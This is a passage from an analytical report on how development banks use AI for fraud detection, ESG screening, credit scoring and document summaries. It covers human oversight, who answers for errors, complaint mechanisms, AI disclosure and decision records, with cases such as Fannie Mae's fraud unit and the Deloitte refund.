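The ranking of alerts also needs testing. If an analyst has time for only 20 of 100 alerts, the bottom 80 get no more human attention than files without an alert. ADB could run the software on 50 companies where its investigators had already found a problem and 50 they had cleared, then count how many of the problems appeared among the alerts analysts normally have time to read.

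### Fannie Mae and the four loan files

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders. The Peking University program counts it as public development finance because it has a public mandate to support affordable housing finance and a federal agency directs it under a conservatorship.

Fannie Mae (2025) launched its Crime Detection Unit with the software company Palantir, starting with loans on multifamily properties, which have at least five homes. The software compares data from many sources and flags unusual patterns, ideally before Fannie Mae buys a loan.

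Before the launch, Fannie Mae tried the software on four past loan files. The software found suspicious patterns in about ten seconds, compared with an estimated two months for people. At the launch, Priscilla Almodovar, then chief executive, said that all four files came from one fraud case involving one broker and doctored financial statements, and that investigators had needed 60 days to detect fraud in two of them (Mortgage Professional America, *Fannie Mae partnership with Palantir will use AI technology*).

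The test shows that the software can compare documents very quickly. It can't show how often the software flags honest loans, because the files came from a known fraud case. Even if all four were fraudulent and the software flagged every one, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. The ten seconds and the 60 days may also measure different work, since investigators may have spent part of the 60 days waiting for records or making sure the evidence would hold up. They would still have to do this work after the software raised an alert.

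By June 2026, Fannie Mae had published no false-alarm rate, precision or recall for the unit, according to the Peking University program. Its ordinary fraud reviews give some idea of what to expect. *FHFA Continues to Monitor and Assess the Adequacy of Fannie Mae's Allowance* (2026), a report by the inspector general of Fannie Mae's regulator (FHFA OIG), describes a review of 126 multifamily loans with signs of high risk. Fannie Mae's staff, outside lawyers and forensic accountants confirmed signs of fraud in seven, or about one in 18. A later review of 44 high-risk loans found none, though a sample of that size can't rule out a fraud rate of up to about 8%.

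Tips seem to have been better leads. In 2024, Fannie Mae opened 193 investigations into multifamily loans and made 87 findings of fraud, although one case could produce several findings. Most findings came from tips by its own staff. But tips depend on somebody noticing a problem. Bill Pulte, Fannie Mae's chairman and the head of its regulator, said investigators could root out only crime they had been told about, according to FedScoop's *Fannie Mae partners with Palantir on mortgage fraud detection tech*. Probably the best argument for software that searches every file is that it could find frauds nobody has reported.

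Investigators would need time to pursue the extra leads, and their workload had already grown since 2022, when only 14 investigations were opened. They would also need experienced supervisors. The Real Deal's *Fannie Mae says multifamily mortgage fraud on decline* (2026) reported that several senior executives had left the multifamily division, including a lawyer who had helped oversee fraud investigations.

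### Harm that isn't in the documents

Even if the software and its reviewer make no errors, a development bank can approve a harmful project when the documents leave out the harm. Suppose a company asks the bank to finance a palm oil plantation. The company's consultant describes the site as unused because nobody has a registered title to it. In fact, 60 families graze cattle there for part of the year, as their grandparents did. When two of them objected, the company's guards threatened them, and no newspaper reported it.

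The consultant's report is wrong, but the AI summarises it accurately and finds no adverse news. A reviewer who checks every statement against its source finds no mistake, even if they caught every seeded error in a test.

How much harm appears in a text depends a good deal on who wrote it. Among the sentences analysts labelled for MALENA, ESG terms had a negative meaning in 10% of those from company disclosures, 26% of those from news reports and 57% of those from independent project evaluations. The gap doesn't prove that companies hide problems, because the texts covered different companies and projects, and evaluators often look for what went wrong. But a bank that screens only what a company publishes will probably see fewer problems than an independent evaluator would.

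*Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk* (Lee, 2026) uses a US mortgage fraud from earlier this decade to show how much easier AI has since made it to forge documents. Software may catch a forger who uses the same invented figures in several files, which reviewers could miss because they rarely compare thousands of files at once. But if the payslips, bank statements and tax return in a single file all agree, the software and the reviewer may both find nothing to question. Someone has to check with the employer, the bank or the tax office, using contact details from outside the file.

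Someone has to visit the plantation, because satellite images might show cattle tracks but not who owns the cattle or whether guards threatened anyone. The visitor should meet families without the company present and shouldn't let the company choose whom to interview. Even then, frightened people may say nothing, so the bank may learn more from a local organisation that the families trust. Communities can also complain to the bank's own complaint body, though they usually do so after the project has caused trouble.

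A bank can at least record in its files where information is missing. "No adverse findings" could mean that several independent sources contradict an allegation, or that the software searched one English-language database and found nothing. The reviewer should record which sources and languages the search covered, and whether anyone has spoken to the people who use the land. An analyst would then be less likely to treat a lack of information as evidence of safety.

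### Covering more companies and understanding them less

The argument for AI screening is that analysts never reach many companies. Everhart (2026), in *Scaling Capital Using AI*, argues that a lack of clear, structured data keeps large investors out of developing economies, partly because they overestimate the risk. IFC built MALENA on data that included more than 200,000 documents and 17,000 company profiles. If an analyst needed two days for each profile, 17,000 would take one person about 155 years. Counts of the companies MALENA covers range from 8,533 in the 2022 paper to 24,000 in IRCAI's *MALENA Machine Learning Environment, Social and Governance Analyst*, both far more than a team of analysts could follow closely.

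In *Why we need critical analysis and a human rights-centred approach*, Dodd (2025) accepts that AI can be crucial to due diligence but warns that it can overlook or misread risks to people, especially when its data is biased, incomplete or out of date. She wants companies to treat its output as a starting point, and to keep talking to the people affected and using expert judgement. She also worries that when a tool correctly flags risky suppliers, a company may drop them instead of using its influence to fix the problem.

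Suppose software flags child labour at a cocoa processor that has applied to a development bank for a loan. Rejecting the company would protect the bank's reputation, but the children might go on working, and the bank would lose its best chance to demand a change. It could instead lend on condition that the company pays for independent inspections and helps the children return to school, and withhold later payments if the company doesn't comply. Some companies won't cooperate, and refusing them is reasonable, but the bank can't tell from the alert alone whether a company will.

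Automatic exclusion would also penalize companies for disclosing problems. A company that publishes 12 pages on accidents at its factories gives the software more negative sentences than a competitor that publishes nothing about accidents. If banks reject companies with high negative scores, managers will learn to disclose less, and the software will detect fewer problems.

Wide coverage is most useful where the alternative is no check, as when monitoring thousands of companies in an investment fund. It is a poor reason to do less fieldwork on a project the bank is about to finance, because the people most at risk may be the least likely to appear in published English text. A bank could use the hours it saves on reading to send specialists to more sites. If it cuts the number of specialists instead, it will know less about the companies it finances, even with records on more companies overall.

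### When an applicant challenges a refusal

Development banks often lend to people and small firms through local lenders. NABARD, for instance, mostly refinances cooperative and regional rural banks, which deal directly with farmers. NABARD's staff would therefore rarely see an application that a local bank's software had wrongly rejected. The applicant would know about the refusal at once and might also know why it was wrong.

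AI scoring could help many of these applicants. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) explains how AI scoring works for people with little credit history. A model might reduce 12 months of bank records to a few measures, such as average income, how much income varies, how often the account is overdrawn and how much is left after essential spending. It then compares these measures with the records of past borrowers who did or didn't repay. A self-employed person with uneven income but steady savings could get a better result than under traditional scoring.

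A credit-scoring model can misread a borrower's records. Suppose a cooperative pays a dairy farmer in cash for her milk during four months of the year. Her bank account shows no income in those months, so the model gives her a low score and the lender refuses the loan because of "irregular income". A loan officer who checks the score against the bank statement will miss the error because the two match. The farmer can correct it by bringing the cooperative's delivery receipts, which were not available to the model or the officer.

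Her challenge therefore adds a check based on different evidence, which a second signature on the same file does not. It can also test refusals, which repayment records can't. For the check to work, she needs to know the actual reason for the decision and where to send her evidence, and to get an answer from a person who can reverse the decision before she has to buy feed. EU law gives individuals some rights to this, but a small company may depend on whatever its lender offers.

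Suppose local lenders refuse 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 100 challenge the decision and reviewers correct 70% of their cases, 14 get their loans. If 5% of the other 900 also complain, 20 of the 65 challenges (31%) concern real errors, compared with about 10% of refusals in a random sample. Challenges are a good way to find errors but, at these rates, would correct only a small share of them. If clearer reasons and help with the paperwork led 60 of the 100 to come forward, reviewers would correct 42 cases at the same 70% rate.

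Many applicants will not challenge a refusal. A farmer can't tell from the phrase "does not meet our criteria" that receipts would help. She may not read the language of the letter, or the bus to the branch may cost more than she can afford. If the cooperative bank is the only lender nearby, she may not want to annoy its staff. Other people may never apply after hearing from a voice assistant that they probably don't qualify, in which case the lender has no decision to review.

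A challenge to a refusal can also reach someone who can't or won't reconsider it. The officer might rerun the model on the same bank statement and get the same score. He might start from the refusal and look for reasons to keep it, so a colleague who hasn't seen the score should read the new evidence first. A local lender may say that it must follow the development bank's eligibility rules, while the development bank says that lending decisions belong to the lender.

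Freddie Mac's underwriting software shows lenders which documents are missing, what makes a loan risky and what to do next, according to the Peking University program. A lender could use this feedback to give the applicant a useful explanation. The university program also calls for complaints mechanisms that people can use, and warns that without them automated systems may hide discrimination from the institution responsible.

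Correcting one farmer's score won't help her neighbours who sell to the same cooperative. A development bank that refinances many lenders can notice the pattern if it requires each of them to report refusals, reasons, challenges and reversals. It could then have the lenders add delivery receipts to the model's data and reconsider everyone they refused for the same reason. It should also look into any lender that reports 2,000 refusals and no challenges, because the applicants probably don't know how to object.

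## Who is responsible when an approved output is wrong

Even if the dairy farmer's delivery receipts lead the lender to reverse its refusal, somebody should still answer for the wrong decision. The loan officer signed it. His manager decided how many files he had to clear in a day, a software company built the model, and the development bank that refinances the lender may have encouraged its use.

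### What a signature can mean

A signature on an AI-assisted document can mean that the signer checked it, had the power to change the outcome, or is accountable for the document. One person can fill all three roles, but a bank often divides them among several people.

Suppose the bank relies on the faulty summary when it decides to finance the irrigation project, and the reservoir floods the homes of the eleven households. Four people had some influence on the result.

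| Person | Did they check the claim about displacement? | Could they have changed the outcome? | What does their signature commit them to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | She read the summary but not page 212 | On paper, but she had 20 minutes and would have had to rewrite the summary herself | The accuracy of the summary |
| Environmental specialist | Only if he opened the assessment | Yes, by refusing clearance | The project's compliance with environmental and social rules |
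| Decider | No | Yes, by rejecting or delaying the loan | The decision to lend |
| Manager who bought the software and set the deadlines | No, she never saw the file | Yes, by allowing more time or requiring page references | Nothing, because she didn't sign |

The manager probably had the most influence over whether anyone would find the error. But investigators who work from the signatures would start with the officer and might never reach the manager.

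### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person operating an automated system can absorb blame, even when they had little control over what happened, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

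One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

A bank's software could mislead the officer in the same way. It might put a green tick beside each sentence for which it has found a source passage. She may think the tick means the sentence is correct, when it means only that the passage is about the same subject.

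Elish based her argument on a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Some operators are at fault. If the officer had a free afternoon and didn't check the displacement claim, she deserves some of the blame. Banks also have more signatories than control rooms have operators. When five people sign a proposal, each can blame the other four, and the bank may end up holding nobody responsible.

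### Should a bank have to prove that oversight works?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and raises a broader objection. It argues from research on automation bias and related problems that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. It concludes that the policies give the public little protection but make flawed tools easier to adopt, because officials can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

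Green wants to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. A bank could apply the same rule by requiring results from tests with seeded errors before it lets staff rely on AI summaries. The Peking University survey reports no catch rate for any of its 20 institutions, so its account of human review would not meet Green's standard.

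The process the AI replaces may never have had to pass such a test. Suppose 4% of consultants' summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch half of them, so 2% of summaries reach the decider with an error. If 2% of AI summaries contain a serious error and reviewers catch only 30% of them, 1.4% of summaries reach the decider with an error. A bank that looked only at the catch rate would reject the AI process, even though fewer errors reach the decider. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, but the evidence should compare whole processes, including the kinds of error each lets through.

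A bank could also gather it without putting anyone at risk. The bank could run the software alongside the existing process for three months and give decision-makers only the human-written summaries.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for control that could justify holding someone responsible. Much of the debate they joined was about autonomous weapons.

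- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and its likely effects, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A bank can test tracking by changing a fact in the environmental assessment, such as whether it lists no displaced households, eleven or 110, and checking whether the summary and the decision change too. If the summary says in all three cases that the project displaces nobody, and no one notices, the process doesn't track displacement, even if an officer approves the summary.

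Tracing an error can lead to someone who never saw the summary. Suppose the vendor's test report warned that the software often skips annexes, and only the manager who bought the software read the warning. The officer knew what the project involved but didn't know about this weakness. The vendor's engineer did, but didn't know the bank would use the software to look for displacement. The manager knew about the weakness and the intended use, so she bears much of the responsibility.

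If nobody had known both facts, the tracing condition would fail, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap. A bank can reduce that risk by having someone read the test results and approve each new use of the software, but the account doesn't specify how much this person must understand. A bank could also appoint an "AI owner" who understands the risks perfectly but has no authority to stop anyone using the system, so it should check the owner's authority as well as their knowledge.

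### The case for a named decision-maker

Defenders of personal sign-off can reply that a named decision-maker still has a reason to check and gives people someone to appeal to. If the manager, the vendor and the officer share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others.

The argument about appeals is strong. The dairy farmer needs someone who can look at her receipts and reverse the refusal, whether or not that person checked the original score. A bank can name someone to do this without deciding in advance that they will take the blame.

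The case for incentives is weaker when they apply only to the reviewer. Bonuses did not clearly improve people's checking in the experiments on emissions figures and AI answers, and an officer who fears blame still has only 20 minutes. Incentives should work better on whoever controls the time and tools. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and each error costs €20,000 to put right, the expected cost is €400 per summary. A review that costs €25 and catches 60% of errors would cut that by €240, so a bank that pays for its errors has good reason to fund the review. It has much less reason to do so if the households bear the cost and the officer takes the blame.

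A bank should therefore name a person who can reverse the decision, but judge blame by what each person knew and could change. In the irrigation case, the manager would probably bear more of the blame than the officer.

### Why it is hard to sue a multilateral bank

People can generally sue a national promotional bank in its own country's courts. Founding treaties and national laws give multilateral banks such as the World Bank immunities to stop any one member state from interfering through its courts. These immunities also make it hard for people outside a bank to enforce a claim for harm. *Accountability Mechanisms of Multilateral Development Banks and the Law of International Responsibility* argues that in nearly 80 years these banks have largely escaped legal critique, leaving the harm they caused without a remedy.

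In the best-known recent challenge, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, villagers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued IFC in the United States over a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. In 2019, the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have the same immunity under US law as foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was not based on commercial activity in the United States. The eleven households would face similar obstacles in an American court, even if they could prove that an AI had left them out.

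### What complaint bodies can do

People affected by a project can instead go to the bank's complaint body. At the World Bank, this is the Inspection Panel, which the board set up in 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes it as a concession won by people displaced by Bank projects, notably through India's campaign against dams on the Narmada river.

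The Panel is independent of the Bank's management and reports to the board, but it is not a court, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*. A complaint must come from at least two people who live in the country of a project that the World Bank's public-sector lending arms are financing or considering (Accountability Console). Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* says people can complain before the board approves a project and for up to 15 months after it closes. If the eleven households heard about the reservoir in time, they could complain while the bank could still redesign it.

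A separate body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), deals with investments by IFC and projects covered by MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurer. The Bank Information Center notes that CAO can start an investigation on its own initiative, which the Panel cannot do. That power could be important for software errors, because the people affected may not know that the same error affected others.

A finding that a bank broke its rules doesn't guarantee a remedy. In Bolivia, the World Bank's Inspection Panel traced harm from a road project to management's failure to follow Bank policies, but the communities still report receiving no redress, according to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*. Gawel (2025) reported in *Will the World Bank's accountability structure overhaul weaken it?* that IFC was piloting a new approach to remedy that did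 not include direct financial compensation.

The reverse happened in Cambodia, where people were promised help without a finding of fault. CAO investigated IFC's investments in six microfinance lenders after 18 borrowers complained. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026), they reported losing land and going short of food, and some families said children had left school to help repay debts. CAO found that IFC had not properly assessed the risks to vulnerable borrowers. IFC's management replied that its sustainability rules covered what borrowers did with a loan, while separate principles covered how they received and repaid it.

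In June 2026, IFC's board agreed with management that there had been no breach of policy, but it approved a special plan to help the 18 people, with a local facilitator and possible changes to their loans (IFC (2026)). CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the announcement, according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (Dooley (2026)).

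The plan may help the borrowers, but without an agreed account of what went wrong, other lenders have less reason to change. The board also told CAO to suspend its open cases on financial consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones while the board discusses the policy (CAO, 2026). If an AI model overestimated farmers' income and an IFC-backed microfinance lender therefore gave them loans they couldn't repay, CAO would probably have to turn away their complaint, regardless of the model's role. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia World Banks IFC Rejects Microfinance Harm Findings* (2026) argues that the board has in effect accepted that microfinance borrowers are not people affected by a project.

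### The merger of the complaint bodies

The World Bank Group is merging its complaint bodies (the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO) into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism, which its boards approved on 8 June 2026 (World Bank (2026)). The new body will investigate compliance, help settle disputes, give advice and report to the boards. The Bank has promised that the new policy will not weaken existing protections. Until the new body takes over, the existing bodies keep their own rules.

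Many details that will determine its independence are still undecided. The Heinrich Böll Foundation reported on 1 October 2026 that the new policy was still in development. The boards were also recruiting a head. In the meantime, the Inspection Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, is running CAO (Dabang, 2026, *Nigeria's Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*). The Bretton Woods Project criticises the Bank for releasing the task force's final report only after the boards had voted. It also quotes the law professor Danny Bradlow, who argues that the investigators can be truly independent only if the board appoints them and management has no say over their work.

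The new policy could address AI directly by giving investigators access to software records and letting them start a case when they see the same error in several projects. If it keeps only the Panel's power to respond to complaints, the merged body will be less able to find such patterns than CAO is now.

### Could a community discover that AI was involved?

*Digitalization, development banks and deficiencies* (2026) argues that multilateral banks' complaint systems are poorly suited to digital projects. The banks developed these systems in response to harm from physical infrastructure such as dams. The systems are therefore designed for risks that can be listed in advance, and they define affected people by where they live. The effects of a digital system can reach much further and be harder to foresee.

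The article is about digital projects that banks finance, but its argument also helps with AI that banks use in their own work. If AI contributes to a decision about a dam, the harm is still physical and local. The eleven households don't need to know that software was involved to complain that the reservoir will flood their homes. An investigator could then find that the bank had failed to assess resettlement, which may be all the households need.

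Other communities would need to know how the bank missed the displacement in this summary. If the same software left displacement out of 40 others, investigators would discover that only by asking how this error happened. The people affected by those projects might live in ten countries and never hear of each other.

Eligibility is a bigger obstacle when the harm comes from data and is scattered. In September 2024, leaders of six Ecuadorian organisations, including Indigenous, Afro-descendant and transgender groups, complained about a World Bank project on national statistics. The board agreed not to investigate, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate*. The Bank Information Center cites the case as an example of narrow eligibility rules preventing scrutiny of serious harm. The project wasn't about AI, but people wrongly scored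 by an algorithm could face the same rules.

Outsiders can bring an algorithm's effects to light. In Jordan, Human Rights Watch argued that a flawed algorithm was excluding people from Takaful, a cash programme that the World Bank supports. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Jordan HRW report claims flawed algorithms exclude people from cash support*, the Bank defended Takaful as one of the most cost-effective poverty reduction programmes in Jordan but said it was working with the Jordanian agency to refine the algorithm. An affected family could see that it had received no money but would have needed much more information to tell whether the algorithm had treated it wrongly.

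Complaint bodies have begun trying AI themselves. In Thapa (2024), part of *Developing AI for development*, a specialist at the Inter-American Development Bank's complaint body describes asking a chatbot how a project leader would respond to a complaint. Thapa considers AI risky for sorting complex complaints, and perhaps unnecessary because few arrive. A complaint may be the first document to mention the eleven households, so a person should read all of it.

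### What AI disclosure statements reveal

A bank could disclose AI's role in its work, as the World Bank does in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's World Development Report. The report lists models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI that the team used to code and label unstructured data, and tools that helped to clarify and shorten drafts. According to the report, the team closely monitored all uses of AI, and the authors developed, reviewed and verified every judgement and conclusion.

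Readers can learn from the statement which models the team used and for what kind of work, but not which figures depend on the labels, how many labels people checked or how many were wrong. An author can also verify a conclusion without verifying the data behind it. If a model mislabelled 600 of 20,000 records, an author could confirm that the text matches the resulting chart without noticing any of the errors.

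On the copyright page, however, the Bank accepts no responsibility for errors in the work or for claims arising from AI programs it doesn't own or control. The exclusion for AI programs seems to cover the outside models named in the disclosure. The Bank also reserves its immunities. Such disclaimers protect an institution from legal claims and don't mean that its authors were careless. Still, a reader who found a serious mistake would have an assurance that people had checked the work, but no promise that the Bank would take responsibility for the mistake.

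Researchers at the Public Development Finance Research Program at Peking University accept full responsibility for their report's accuracy and conclusions. They state that AI helped to find literature, summarise cases and draft some sections, which they don't identify, and that researchers checked and revised the results. They also claim that AI made no decisions about excluding cases. Readers can question this claim only because the methods section mentions that a language model did the first screening.

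A more useful statement would describe a check that someone else could repeat, such as "A model labelled 20,000 records. Two analysts independently labelled a random 400, and the model matched their agreed label for 376." Readers would know that agreement was 94%, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 96%, and could ask for the 400 records. One more line could name a person to contact about errors.

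Statements in research reports also do little to help households affected by a loan. They would need a notice in the project's environmental and social documents, in a language they read, explaining what the software did and how to correct any errors.

### The Deloitte refund

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained errors made by AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The report passed human sign-off, and the department published it in July.

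Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a law professor who hadn't written it. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte gave up the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

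Rudge could catch the errors because he knew the field and the references were public, but an internal bank summary has no readers like him. The original report had not disclosed the use of AI, so readers had no warning to check for invented sources.

Deloitte bore the cost of the refund, not whoever had signed the report, which is some evidence against the idea that the person closest to an error always gets the blame. But the refund depended on Deloitte's contract with the department, and its size was unrelated to harm to jobseekers. If a consultant's AI left eleven households out of an environmental assessment, the borrower might recover some of the fee, but the households would get none of it because they had no contract with the consultant.

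Banks and borrowers could use their own contracts to require consultants to disclose how they used AI, keep the records and pay for corrections. The project's budget could also include money for people harmed by an error, so they don't have to wait while the bank, borrower and consultant argue about who should pay.

### Records for reconstructing a decision

Investigators can assign responsibility fairly only if they can find out what each person saw and did. Darapaneni and colleagues propose keeping a "decision–action lineage", an auditable record that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. Where several AI agents work together, each handoff gets its own entry.

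This chain shows how information became an action. A bank also needs records of staff workload and authority. Without them, the file will contain detailed evidence against the officer and none about the conditions her manager set.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Source files, including any the software couldn't open | Whether page 212 was available to the software |
| Model version, instructions and the passages it retrieved | Whether the error arose in the search or in the writing |
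| The output exactly as the reviewer saw it, with links and highlights | What she could have noticed |
| The reviewer's deadline, other work and power to reject | Whether she had a fair chance to find the error |
| Pages she checked and changes she made | Whether anyone compared the claim with its source |
| Documents that each later signer received | Who relied on the summary alone |
| The final decision, its reasons and the actions that followed | Whether the error affected the outcome |
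| Test results, known weaknesses and the name of whoever approved this use | Who knew about the risk beforehand |
| Complaints, corrections and a list of other files the same version processed | Who else the error may have harmed |

The bank should save the output itself, because running the same instructions years later may produce a different summary, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. If a project takes 18 months to prepare and six years to build, and people can complain for another 15 months, the bank needs to keep the records for almost nine years. Some records will contain personal information about households or staff, so the bank should restrict access, but the complaint body should be able to read them without management's permission.

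If staff know that the software logs which pages they open, they may open page 212 just to look diligent. A short note of what the officer found there is better evidence of review. Records of the software's own work have fewer such problems. If they show that one version skipped the annexes in the irrigation file, the bank can list all the other projects that version summarised and have someone read their annexes before construction starts.
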